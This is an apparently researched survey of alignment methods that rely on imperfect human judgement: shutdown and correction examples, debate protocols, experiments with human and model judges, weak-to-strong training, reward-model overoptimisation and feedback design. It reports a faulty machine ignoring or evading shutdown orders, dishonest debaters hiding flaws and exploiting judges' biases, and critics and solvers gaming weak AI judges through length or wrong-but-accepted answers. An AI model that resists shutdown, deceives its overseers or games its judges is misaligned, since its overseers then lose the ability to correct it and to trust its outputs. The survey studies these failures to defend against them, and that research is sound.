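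The assistant needs a simulated person to train with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models. Two maximised reward, three imitated recordings of five real people, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both reward maximisers and the most predictive model from each of the other two kinds. A lower prediction error means the model gave higher probabilities to what real people did.

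| Simulated person | Prediction error | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built far too fast and predicted people's actions poorly. The imitators predicted individual actions best, but their small errors accumulated, so they fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested it with the others. The assistants trained with the combined models generally did best. As in Milli and Dragan's experiment, the most predictive model wasn't the most useful for training an assistant.

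An assistant trained with a combined model also helped real people, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house than they did alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. The assistant learned from corrections and, when a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, removed others like them.

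This is good evidence that an imperfect model of a person can be accurate enough for a well-defined task. It is weaker evidence about whether assistants accept correction in general, because this assistant had no off switch to disable and each house had an exact blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest prompting one model to play the person and another to judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant's performance would then depend on how realistically a language model can imitate a user.

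### Can correction work without a human model?

Even a correct model of the person doesn't guarantee that a machine will accept correction. In one of Carey's examples, a safe plan is worth 1, and a risky plan is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which and tells the machine what to do. But one machine in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the −50 outcome at 54. That machine models the person correctly, but because it treats its reward function as certain, it takes the risky plan whatever the person says and ignores an order to shut down. The error leads to the −50 outcome 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the best outcome is worth.

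Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded rule to shut down when told to. The person orders the safe plan and shuts the machine down if it takes the risky one, which earns 0.9 on average. This protection fails if the faulty machine can take a route where nobody can order it to shut down. Designers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then it would also shut down when nothing was wrong. They could instead give it exactly the reward it expected from carrying on, an approach known as utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the shutdown order slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it increases the reward even slightly.

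Other proposals try to avoid relying on the machine's view of the person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes machines that act as if nobody will ever switch them off, and so have no reason to prevent it. Wängberg and colleagues mention machines that prefer to be off, which would shut themselves down before doing much damage. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. The machine must also have no incentive to remove the module, but Carey leaves open how to achieve this. These approaches rely less on assumptions about people and more on designers getting part of the machine right.

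The earlier example gives a rough idea of when a fixed rule to ask first is worthwhile. If the person errs 40% of the time and the machine's beliefs about the action are correct, following the rule yields 0.12 less per decision than acting at once. If the machine is wrong and the action is harmful half the time instead of 10% of the time, acting at once is worth −1.5 and asking is worth −0.5, so the rule gains 1. The rule would therefore be worth having if the machine were this badly wrong in more than about one decision in nine.

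The rule still depends on human judgement, because someone has to decide when to stop the machine. Designers, rather than the machine, would have to choose a person who can judge well and quickly enough. For the car taking a toddler to preschool, that might be a parent or a remote operator.

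## Do methods that help people judge hard questions survive flawed judges?

An off switch or a rating is useful only if the person can tell good results from bad ones. People often can't do this unaided, for example when the result is a large program or a long proof. Debate makes this easier, because two AI systems argue until their disagreement narrows to one small point, and the judge only has to settle that point.

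*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One debater writes the change, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single call to a software library, then to which version of the library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the program.

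Debate still assumes that people judge these small points reliably, that false arguments don't sway them more than true ones, and that their errors are independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions the first assumption for AI safety research. Breaking such research into parts can leave questions that experts disagree on, such as how relevant an experiment is to whether a system is hiding its aims.

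### A 5% error rate in a long argument

Suppose an honest debater defends a true conclusion with an argument whose steps are all correct and all necessary, and the judge misjudges 5% of steps. Without a debate, a judge who checked every step would reject the argument after a single mistake. In a debate, the dishonest opponent picks one step to dispute, and the judge rules only on that step. The table shows the chance that the judge wrongly rejects the argument.

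| Steps | Judge checks every step, random errors | Debate, random errors | Debate, systematic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% | 99.4% |

When the judge's errors are random, the opponent can't predict which step the judge will get wrong, so the length of the argument doesn't matter. A majority vote of five independent judges would reduce the error rate to about 0.1%.

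The last column assumes that the judge always gets the same 5% of questions wrong, that these questions appear among the steps by chance, and that the opponent has learned which they are. The opponent then needs only one such step, and adding judges who get the same questions wrong wouldn't help. A dishonest debater could also defend a false conclusion by placing the flaw in a step the judge gets wrong.

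Irving, who co-wrote the original debate paper, describes debate as a shortcut through a huge calculation that relies on human judgment at many points. If people are systematically biased, the full calculation may give the wrong answer even without the shortcut.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a partial defence. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the judge's answers with any others on up to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive that many errors. She therefore loses on some true claims, because they depend on a few crucial judgements.

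The proposal also has to specify which questions ε refers to. People might be wrong on only 5% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer nearly every dispute into that 5%. ε is also hard to measure, as a reader of the post objected, because many of the questions have no known answers. One suggestion in reply was to spend more time and expertise on a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little, but this sets ε by what keeps the system useful rather than by how often people are wrong.

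### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the earlier example about counting primes, the honest debater knew which half of the range had a false count. In practice, a debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reports tests with human debaters and judges in which dishonest debaters could often deliberately produce such arguments, known as obfuscated arguments.

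Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has found its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it is prime picks some number X, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater guesses which range to challenge, and the dishonest debater keeps splitting that range in the same way, the debate will almost certainly end at a small range that contains no factor.

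If the honest debater points out that a proven test contradicts the claims, the dishonest debater can answer that the test's proof must have a flaw somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to reject this trick, but they found no similar sign of dishonesty in debates about physics. There, a dishonest debater would choose a supporting claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that had about a 50% chance of being true anyway. They would then support that claim with others chosen the same way, without knowing which of their claims were false.

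Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile as dishonest ones, so the two look much the same to the judge. One debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and neither can point to it. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final small question to favour the right side. They consider this an unreasonable expectation, and a judge who errs 5% of the time could not justify that much confidence.

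### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question a person can answer. Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses points if she is wrong.

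Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random, says that 90% is too low, and a person then decides whether the subclaim is true, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. On average she gains nothing, so hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her if she doesn't know where it is either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't profitably dispute, without using too much more computation than she does.

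Bob could also cast doubt on an honest argument by giving all its subclaims slightly low probabilities. The protocol therefore protects only arguments that are stable, meaning that

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

where ρ (rho) is a modest number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. For a chain of ten necessary steps ρ is 10, so a 5% doubt about each step can add up to a 50% doubt about the conclusion. Alice may lose with such a chain even if every step is true. This errs on the side of safety, since the protocol can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones.

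Under these guarantees, an honest Alice can count on a reward of only 1 / ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, which may be a weak training signal. The amount of computation Bob is allowed in the proof also grows at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per level.

Prover-estimator debate drops the assumption that debaters can find every flaw, but its theorems still assume that the person's final answer is correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that earlier formal work on debate likewise uses human judgements to define what is correct. It states its own guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Nobody had tested prover-estimator debate with people when UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda appeared, and the agenda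 calls for such tests.

### Experiments with human judges

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and that answer is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. The debaters, most of them from a university debating team, could show the judge short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

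The judges' mistakes suggest that debate may improve as debaters become more skilled. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the consultant had obscured the evidence, which a better consultant would presumably do more often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a later experiment in which stronger consultants made judges less accurate. However, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 was the debater or consultant.

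In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate also helped when language models did the debating and only the debaters could see the source text. The same year, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton removed this information gap, and debate no longer consistently beat having the judge answer directly. Debate may help mainly by giving judges facts they lack.

More recent studies test whether debate can also correct beliefs that judges already hold. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues used claims about little-known science and technology, and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

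| Study | Difficulty for the judge | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Cannot read the story | 74% | 84% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Has prior beliefs about COVID-19 | 61.4% before, 60.0% after | 63.2% before, 70.1% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Not an expert, and may start with a false belief | 51.3% before, 48.8% after | 41.3% before, 57.6% after |

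Debate helped people in all three studies, while consultancy didn't improve on their starting beliefs in the two studies that measured those beliefs. But 57.6% accuracy is still a poor basis for training, because more than four in ten verdicts were wrong.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups. When they combined people's verdicts after a debate and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding did not improve accuracy. These results are an early answer to some of the questions in UK AISI's agenda, which include whether weighting by confidence, pooling judgements and discussion improve alignment. Other questions in the agenda are whether raters do better with more time and how small changes to a protocol's inputs affect its results.

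### Debates written to exploit biases

Liu and colleagues used detective stories to test how judges fare against a debater who targets their biases, which the experiments above don't show. Two language models each accused a different suspect, and the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias. The rewritten speeches were longer, used impressive jargon, contained logical fallacies or repeated an early framing of the case. In some debates the side with the rewritten speeches accused the real culprit, and in others it accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

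The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Each technique had an effect of between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant alone. Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a trick. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so a typical attempt at manipulation may have less effect. But training would apply a similar filter, because it rewards whatever wins. The result doesn't show that falsehood has an advantage, since the tricks were available to both sides. If honest and dishonest debaters used them equally well, the effects might partly cancel out.

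Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. But the study used only four stories, and that side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain part of the gap.

### When a model is the judge

Developers can't ask people to judge millions of debates, so they often use a weaker AI model as the judge instead. In Carro and colleagues' study, the benefits to people mostly didn't extend to models. When no beliefs were induced, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. For most of the other models, the change wasn't statistically significant.

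One study's panels of model judges show why independence matters. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate, but not the identical ones. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come only from using different models.

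Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model through debate. One copy of the model solved mathematics problems, another criticised its solutions, and a weaker model with fixed parameters decided whether each solution was right. For comparison, they trained a model whose judge saw only the solutions.

Debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. More importantly, adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Without one, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and accuracy fell after its peak. Lasting reliability matters because developers who have no answer key can't tell when to stop training.

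Debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues restricted the critic. In early runs, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful explanation. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless designers add a restriction of this kind. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate, but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

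Stronger systems will probably make judging harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Does a strong model learn the task or the flaws?

Developers could train a capable model on flawed judgements instead of correcting the judge, and hope that the model learns the task anyway. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation, and usually study it with a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. Burns and colleagues found in 2023 that the student can outperform its teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes such gains to differences in what the two models have learned. For example, a student that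 is right 60% of the time can reach 75% after training on the answers of a teacher that is right 70% of the time.

Imagine ten equally common kinds of question and two teachers who are each right 70% of the time. One makes mistakes at random, while the other is always right on seven kinds and always wrong on three. A student that learns the most common answer to each kind will be almost perfect with the first teacher, but no better than 70% with the second. To do better than 70%, it has to rely on what it already knows. Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse simple models in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In one of them, the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and gets the hard ones from its own earlier training.

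Students don't reliably avoid their teacher's systematic errors. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), they still do worse than models trained on correct labels, and recent theory attributes this partly to mistakes inherited from the teacher. Burns and colleagues proposed training only briefly on the teacher's labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in a simplified setting with biased labels, brief training doesn't lead the student to the right answers even with unlimited data.

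A teacher's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a simple kind of student learning from several flawed teachers inherits only some of their errors. Weighting the teachers by all their errors can be worse, by an arbitrarily large factor, than weighting them by only the errors the student inherits. Language models may inherit human mistakes especially easily, because they have already learned many of them from human writing.

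## Which ways of learning and optimising depend least on the human model?

Developers can't remove people's mistakes from the data once the choices have been made, but they can decide how much to infer from each choice and how strongly a system should optimise for what it has learned. Some of these decisions make the system depend less on the human model, but each protects against only some of the ways the model can be wrong.

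### Allowing for several human models

A method that relies on a single human model can become almost certain of a person's preference after one choice. Suppose A and B differ in value by 10 units, and the method starts with even odds on which is better. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and the person picks B, the odds that B is better become about 22,000 to 1. If it instead assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues did, someone who prefers A would still pick B about 5% of the time. One choice then can't raise the odds above 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1.

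This assumption mixes two human models, a Boltzmann-rational person and a person tossing a coin, which caps how far one choice can shift the odds. If the person's true preference also shows in smaller choices, between options that differ by one unit, four of those choices outweigh a slip with the cap, compared with 11 without it. But the cap doesn't help much against a systematic error. Four large choices that all go wrong for the same reason push the odds to 130,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong preference, because the method treats them as independent.

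Wider mixtures cover more kinds of mistake. The driver who took the 50-minute road probably likes short drives (73%) if her only alternative took 60 minutes, but probably doesn't (12%) if the alternatives took 30 and 40 minutes. A method that assigns equal probability to both choice sets gives 47%. It has learned almost nothing from the drive, which is better than being confidently wrong. If she later takes the 60-minute road, that rules out the choice set with the 30- and 40-minute alternatives, and her subsequent drives can show which road she prefers.

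*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models making decisions over several rounds. It estimates their preferences together with their precision, their tendency to repeat themselves, their lapses, and how often they plan to the end rather than one step ahead. It then averages the preferences over the possible explanations of the behaviour, weighting each by its probability.

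A mixture helps only if one of its models is roughly right and the models predict different behaviour. The cake lover and the anti-rational cake hater behave identically, so a mixture's choice between them depends entirely on their initial probabilities. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses no explicit human model. It trains a program on tasks with known rewards to infer rewards directly from behaviour, whereas Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1 learned the planner first. The directly trained program could allow for any consistent mistake, as long as people make it in the same way in new tasks.

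### Treating unexplained behaviour as weak evidence

A method can also estimate β while it runs and learn less from people whose behaviour it can't explain. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) did this for a small drone flying around a walking person. The drone's human model assumes that the person walks straight to a known destination. After each step, the drone updates its probabilities for about ten possible values of β, which the researchers interpret as confidence in the human model rather than a trait of the person.

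This confidence can fall sharply after a single step. Suppose the drone is 99% sure that β is 10 and gives the remaining 1% to β being 0.05, and the person takes a step that seems one unit worse than the alternative. That step has a probability of about 0.00005 if β is 10 and 0.49 if β is 0.05, so the drone's confidence that β is 10 drops to about 1%. It then predicts a wider range of paths and leaves the person more room.

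Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying around them. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's human model, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance, and it arrived sooner than drones with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. Inferring β did no harm when the human model was right.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, used the same idea to learn what people want. Imagine a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's model includes the distance to the table but not the distance to people. Her push happens to lower the arm, so a standard method learns that she wants it nearer the table. Bobu and colleagues' method checks whether she could have lowered it more easily:

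β ≈ number of joints / (2 × (effort of her push − least effort with the same effect))

If a person gives a seven-joint robot arm a push of 10 units when 9.5 would have lowered it just as much, β is 7. If 3 units would have been enough, β is 0.5, so the person was probably trying to change something else, and the robot learns less from the push. Twelve people tested this method by correcting a real arm as it carried a cup. When they corrected something outside the robot's model, the method led to significantly lower regret than one that learned from every push as if the model could explain it. When the model included what they were correcting, there was no significant difference.

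A more flexible model makes such mistakes harder to notice. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that such a model may explain a correction fairly well even when the person wants something the model doesn't include. The robot would then mistake misspecification for slight noise until it had seen many more corrections. This is a serious limitation for RLHF, where the reward model is usually a large neural network. A consistent bias is also hard to detect, because raters swayed by a confident tone give the same ratings as rational people who value confidence.

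Methods for RLHF can estimate β for each rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) did this with feedback from 1,500 people and found that raters who spoke English fluently were slightly more reliable. But one number per rater can't represent someone who is reliable except when a particular bias comes into play. The method of Horter and colleagues, which uses a language model to set β for each comparison, can reduce the influence of those comparisons alone. In their simulations it still helped when most labels were biased:

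| Share of labels that favour the biased answer | Accuracy with fixed β | Accuracy with varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The method can correct a systematic error because the language model supplies knowledge about biases that isn't in the choices themselves.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't assign scores to answers. It first trains a program to predict how often people prefer one answer to another, for any pair. It then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

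best policy = the π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

If the predictions are accurate, this policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any rival. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit gives B and C the same score, because each wins 55% of its comparisons on average, even though people clearly prefer B to C. Nash learning gives A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. This mix wins exactly 50% of its comparisons against each answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that some randomness is unavoidable when no answer has a majority over all the others. Users may therefore get different answers to the same question.

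If one answer does have such a majority, Nash learning always chooses it. In the earlier example with five raters, it would choose A, which most of them preferred to B and to C, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit chose B. Adding or removing C would make no difference. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies of an answer don't affect the result either, although near-copies still can.

They also report that, when β is large, Nash learning has a worst-case distortion of about β/2, which is roughly the lowest that any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater. This guarantee is weak, since at β = 10 it would allow the best answer to be worth about five times as much as the chosen ones. It also assumes that individual raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, which Nash learning doesn't otherwise need.

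In an experiment described in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained with Nash learning to summarise text won 59.8% of comparisons against the same model trained with RLHF. But Nash learning trains a model to win comparisons, so the result doesn't show that raters were right to prefer its summaries. If most raters prefer flattery, Nash learning will train the model to flatter them. The training can also be inefficient. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the standard iterative version may explore too few alternatives, and proposes a version that searches for them deliberately.

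### Correcting for mislabelled comparisons

Other methods keep the score but assume that some raters pressed the wrong button. A loss function measures how badly a program's predictions fit the data, and training tries to make it small. If each label has the same probability e of being reversed, developers can use

corrected loss = ((1 − e) × loss for the recorded choice − e × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2e)

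On average, the corrected loss equals the loss the program would have had if no labels were reversed. For example, if people really prefer A 90% of the time and a fifth of the labels are reversed, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons. The correction recovers the original rate, since (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

The same correction makes a shared bias worse. In the earlier example, A is worth one unit more than B, but B's confident tone reduces A's win rate to 38%. If developers assume that a fifth of the labels are reversed, the correction lowers it to 30%. The program then rates B almost 0.9 units above A, compared with half a unit without the correction.

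*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's error rates instead of assuming one rate for everyone. Its method estimates these error rates together with the likely true preferences, then gives more weight to comparisons it estimates to be more reliable. This can expose one rater's systematic errors, because the other raters don't share them. But if three of five raters share a bias, the method may well score the other two as unreliable.

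Frauen and colleagues also point to "doubly robust" methods for estimating how often raters would prefer a policy's answers. These methods combine a model of preferences with a model of how the compared answers were produced, and only one of the two has to be right. They protect against a wrong formula for raters' choices, but raters may still choose poorly.

### Staying near a reference policy

Developers can also accept that the learned reward function is partly wrong and limit how hard the system pursues it. RLHF usually maximises

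average learned reward − λ × KL divergence from the reference policy

where the reference policy is the system before this training, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Raheja and Pochhi describe the problem this addresses. As the policy moves away from the reference, the learned reward keeps rising, while the true reward rises at first and then falls.

The penalty limits damage from any kind of human error, because it doesn't depend on where the mistake in the reward function came from, but it can't correct the mistake. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, a stronger penalty means a smaller k, which reduces the rise in sycophancy but doesn't remove it.

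The penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how often the reference policy produces answers with extreme errors. The error is heavy-tailed if its extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the reference policy's errors are heavy-tailed, and it produces an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy produces such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least 10 to the average learned reward. The KL divergence is about 0.15 when t is 1,000, but only 0.0003 when t is a million. In the second case, the new policy can gain this reward for almost no penalty, even though it gives ordinary answers 99.999% of the time and is no more useful.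 With a light tail, where the original probability is e^−t, the same change has a divergence of about 10 at either value of t.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. Independence matters because errors might otherwise be largest for mediocre answers. The highest-scoring answers would then mostly be mediocre ones that the reward function overrates.

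Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that a system could exploit with little divergence. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, with a divergence of more than 13. Since light-tailed reward models still lead to overoptimisation in practice, they suspect that the models' errors aren't independent of the true reward. Both models are small by current standards, so newer ones may behave differently.

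Capping the learned reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but it may also remove distinctions people care about. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Keeping every plausible reward function

A more cautious system can keep every reward function consistent with the data and choose a policy that would be acceptable under each. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a set without any rule for how people choose, assuming only an upper limit on how much less value each person's behaviour achieves than the best behaviour would.

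Suppose a careful driver takes road A and loses at most 2 units of value, while a careless driver takes road B and loses at most 10. Road B can then be at most 2 units better than A, and A at most 10 units better than B. These limits hold whether the careless driver is short-sighted, is misinformed or takes B out of habit. A system that minimises its largest possible loss will take A, because it then risks losing 2 units instead of 10.

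Observing another person can only shrink the set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can converge on the right reward functions even if nobody observed was close to optimal, provided their behaviour is varied enough. They also construct cases where the error their method allows can be made arbitrarily small, but two standard approaches stay wrong by a fixed amount. One of these is maximum entropy IRL with a separate β for each person. Methods of this kind tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

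However, the limits must be correct. If the careless driver really loses 15 units, the set may exclude the true reward function. The set can also contain useless reward functions, such as one that gives everything the same value, so Kim and colleagues need further rules for choosing from the set.

Inverse reward design applies similar caution to reward functions that people write themselves. Bobu and colleagues (2020) explain that it treats a designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants in the environments they had in mind. For example, a designer might reward a robot for short routes after testing it only on grass and paving. The tests would have gone equally well whether lava was harmless or disastrous, so the robot can't rule out either, and a pessimistic robot avoids lava. This method helps in situations the designer didn't foresee, but it doesn't correct the designer's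 mistakes about situations they did foresee.

Pessimism is limited by the range of reward functions it considers. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different random samples of the same comparisons, then averaged their scores. A system that optimised only the lowest score could still learn to flatter raters, because all the models would have learned from the same biased raters.

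A system can also be cautious in its assumptions about how the world works. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), a system learns from someone acting in an environment whose transition function differs from that of the system's own environment. The paper bounds how much performance standard maximum causal entropy IRL can lose because of this mismatch. Its robust version trains the system against an imaginary opponent who sometimes replaces the system's actions with harmful ones, to prepare it for unexpected results. The bound concerns the system's performance, so it is compatible with Skalse and Abate's finding that a small error in the transition function can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. The bound doesn't directly cover people with false beliefs, whose actions take effect in a different world from the one they think they are in.

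### Which violations each method covers

| Method | Irrational choices | Missing or false information | Poor planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several human models | Covered if one model describes the mistake | Covered if one model describes what the person knew | Covered if one model describes how the person plans |
| Inferred β | Gives less weight to choices it can't explain, but misses consistent biases | Misses false beliefs that look like different tastes | Misses short-sightedness that looks like different tastes |
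| Nash learning | Covers circular preferences and disagreement, but not bias | Not covered | Not covered |
| Losses for mislabelled comparisons | Cover random mistakes, but not shared bias | Cover only oversights that act like random mistakes | Cover only lapses that act like random mistakes |
| Staying near a reference policy | Limits the damage unless errors are heavy-tailed | Same | Same |
| A known limit on each person's losses | Covered if the limit is correct | Covered if the limit is correct | Covered if the limit is correct |
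| Inverse reward design with pessimism | Not covered if the designer misjudges familiar situations | Covers situations the designer didn't foresee | Not covered if the designer misjudges what the reward leads to in familiar situations |
| IRL robust to wrong dynamics | Not covered | Covers demonstrations from a slightly different environment, but not false beliefs | Not covered |

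## Can the feedback be collected so that the assumptions hold better?

Designers have more options if they haven't collected the feedback yet. They can record how long each choice takes, ask different questions, wait to ask for feedback until people have seen the consequences, or write down principles instead of inferring values. All of these methods still rely on assumptions about people, but some replace a doubtful assumption with a safer one.

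### Response times

Win rates can't tell a strong preference from a very strong one, but response times might, because people usually choose faster when their preference is stronger. Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it favours one of them by a fixed amount b, the boundary. If v is the difference in value between A and B, then

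P(A over B) = sigmoid(2 × b × v)

average response time = (b / v) × tanh(b × v)

tanh(b × v) approaches 1 as b × v grows, so the average time is about b / v for strong preferences. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2b. At β = 1, the two formulas predict the following.

| How much better A is | How often people choose A | Average time, compared with a choice between equals |
|---|---|---|
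| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |
| 100 | Practically always | 2% |

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate a population's average preference when each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Choices alone can't reveal that average, as Procaccia and colleagues proved and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) confirms. The new method counts a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, multiplies each by a weight that depends on the response time t, and takes the average. For quick choices the weight is about

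b / t − 1 / b

At β = 1, a choice that takes 0.05 units of time gets a weight of 8, and one that takes 0.005 gets a weight of 98. In the earlier example, three raters in five valued A ten units above B, and the other two valued B a hundred units above A. A majority vote favours A, but with enough such raters, the weighted average approaches (3 × 10 − 2 × 100) / 5 = −34, which correctly favours B.

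Echenique and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true average for any mix of preferences within fixed limits. Designers don't need to know b, because they can estimate it from how often very quick answers occur. The worst-case distortion then falls to 1, meaning no loss.

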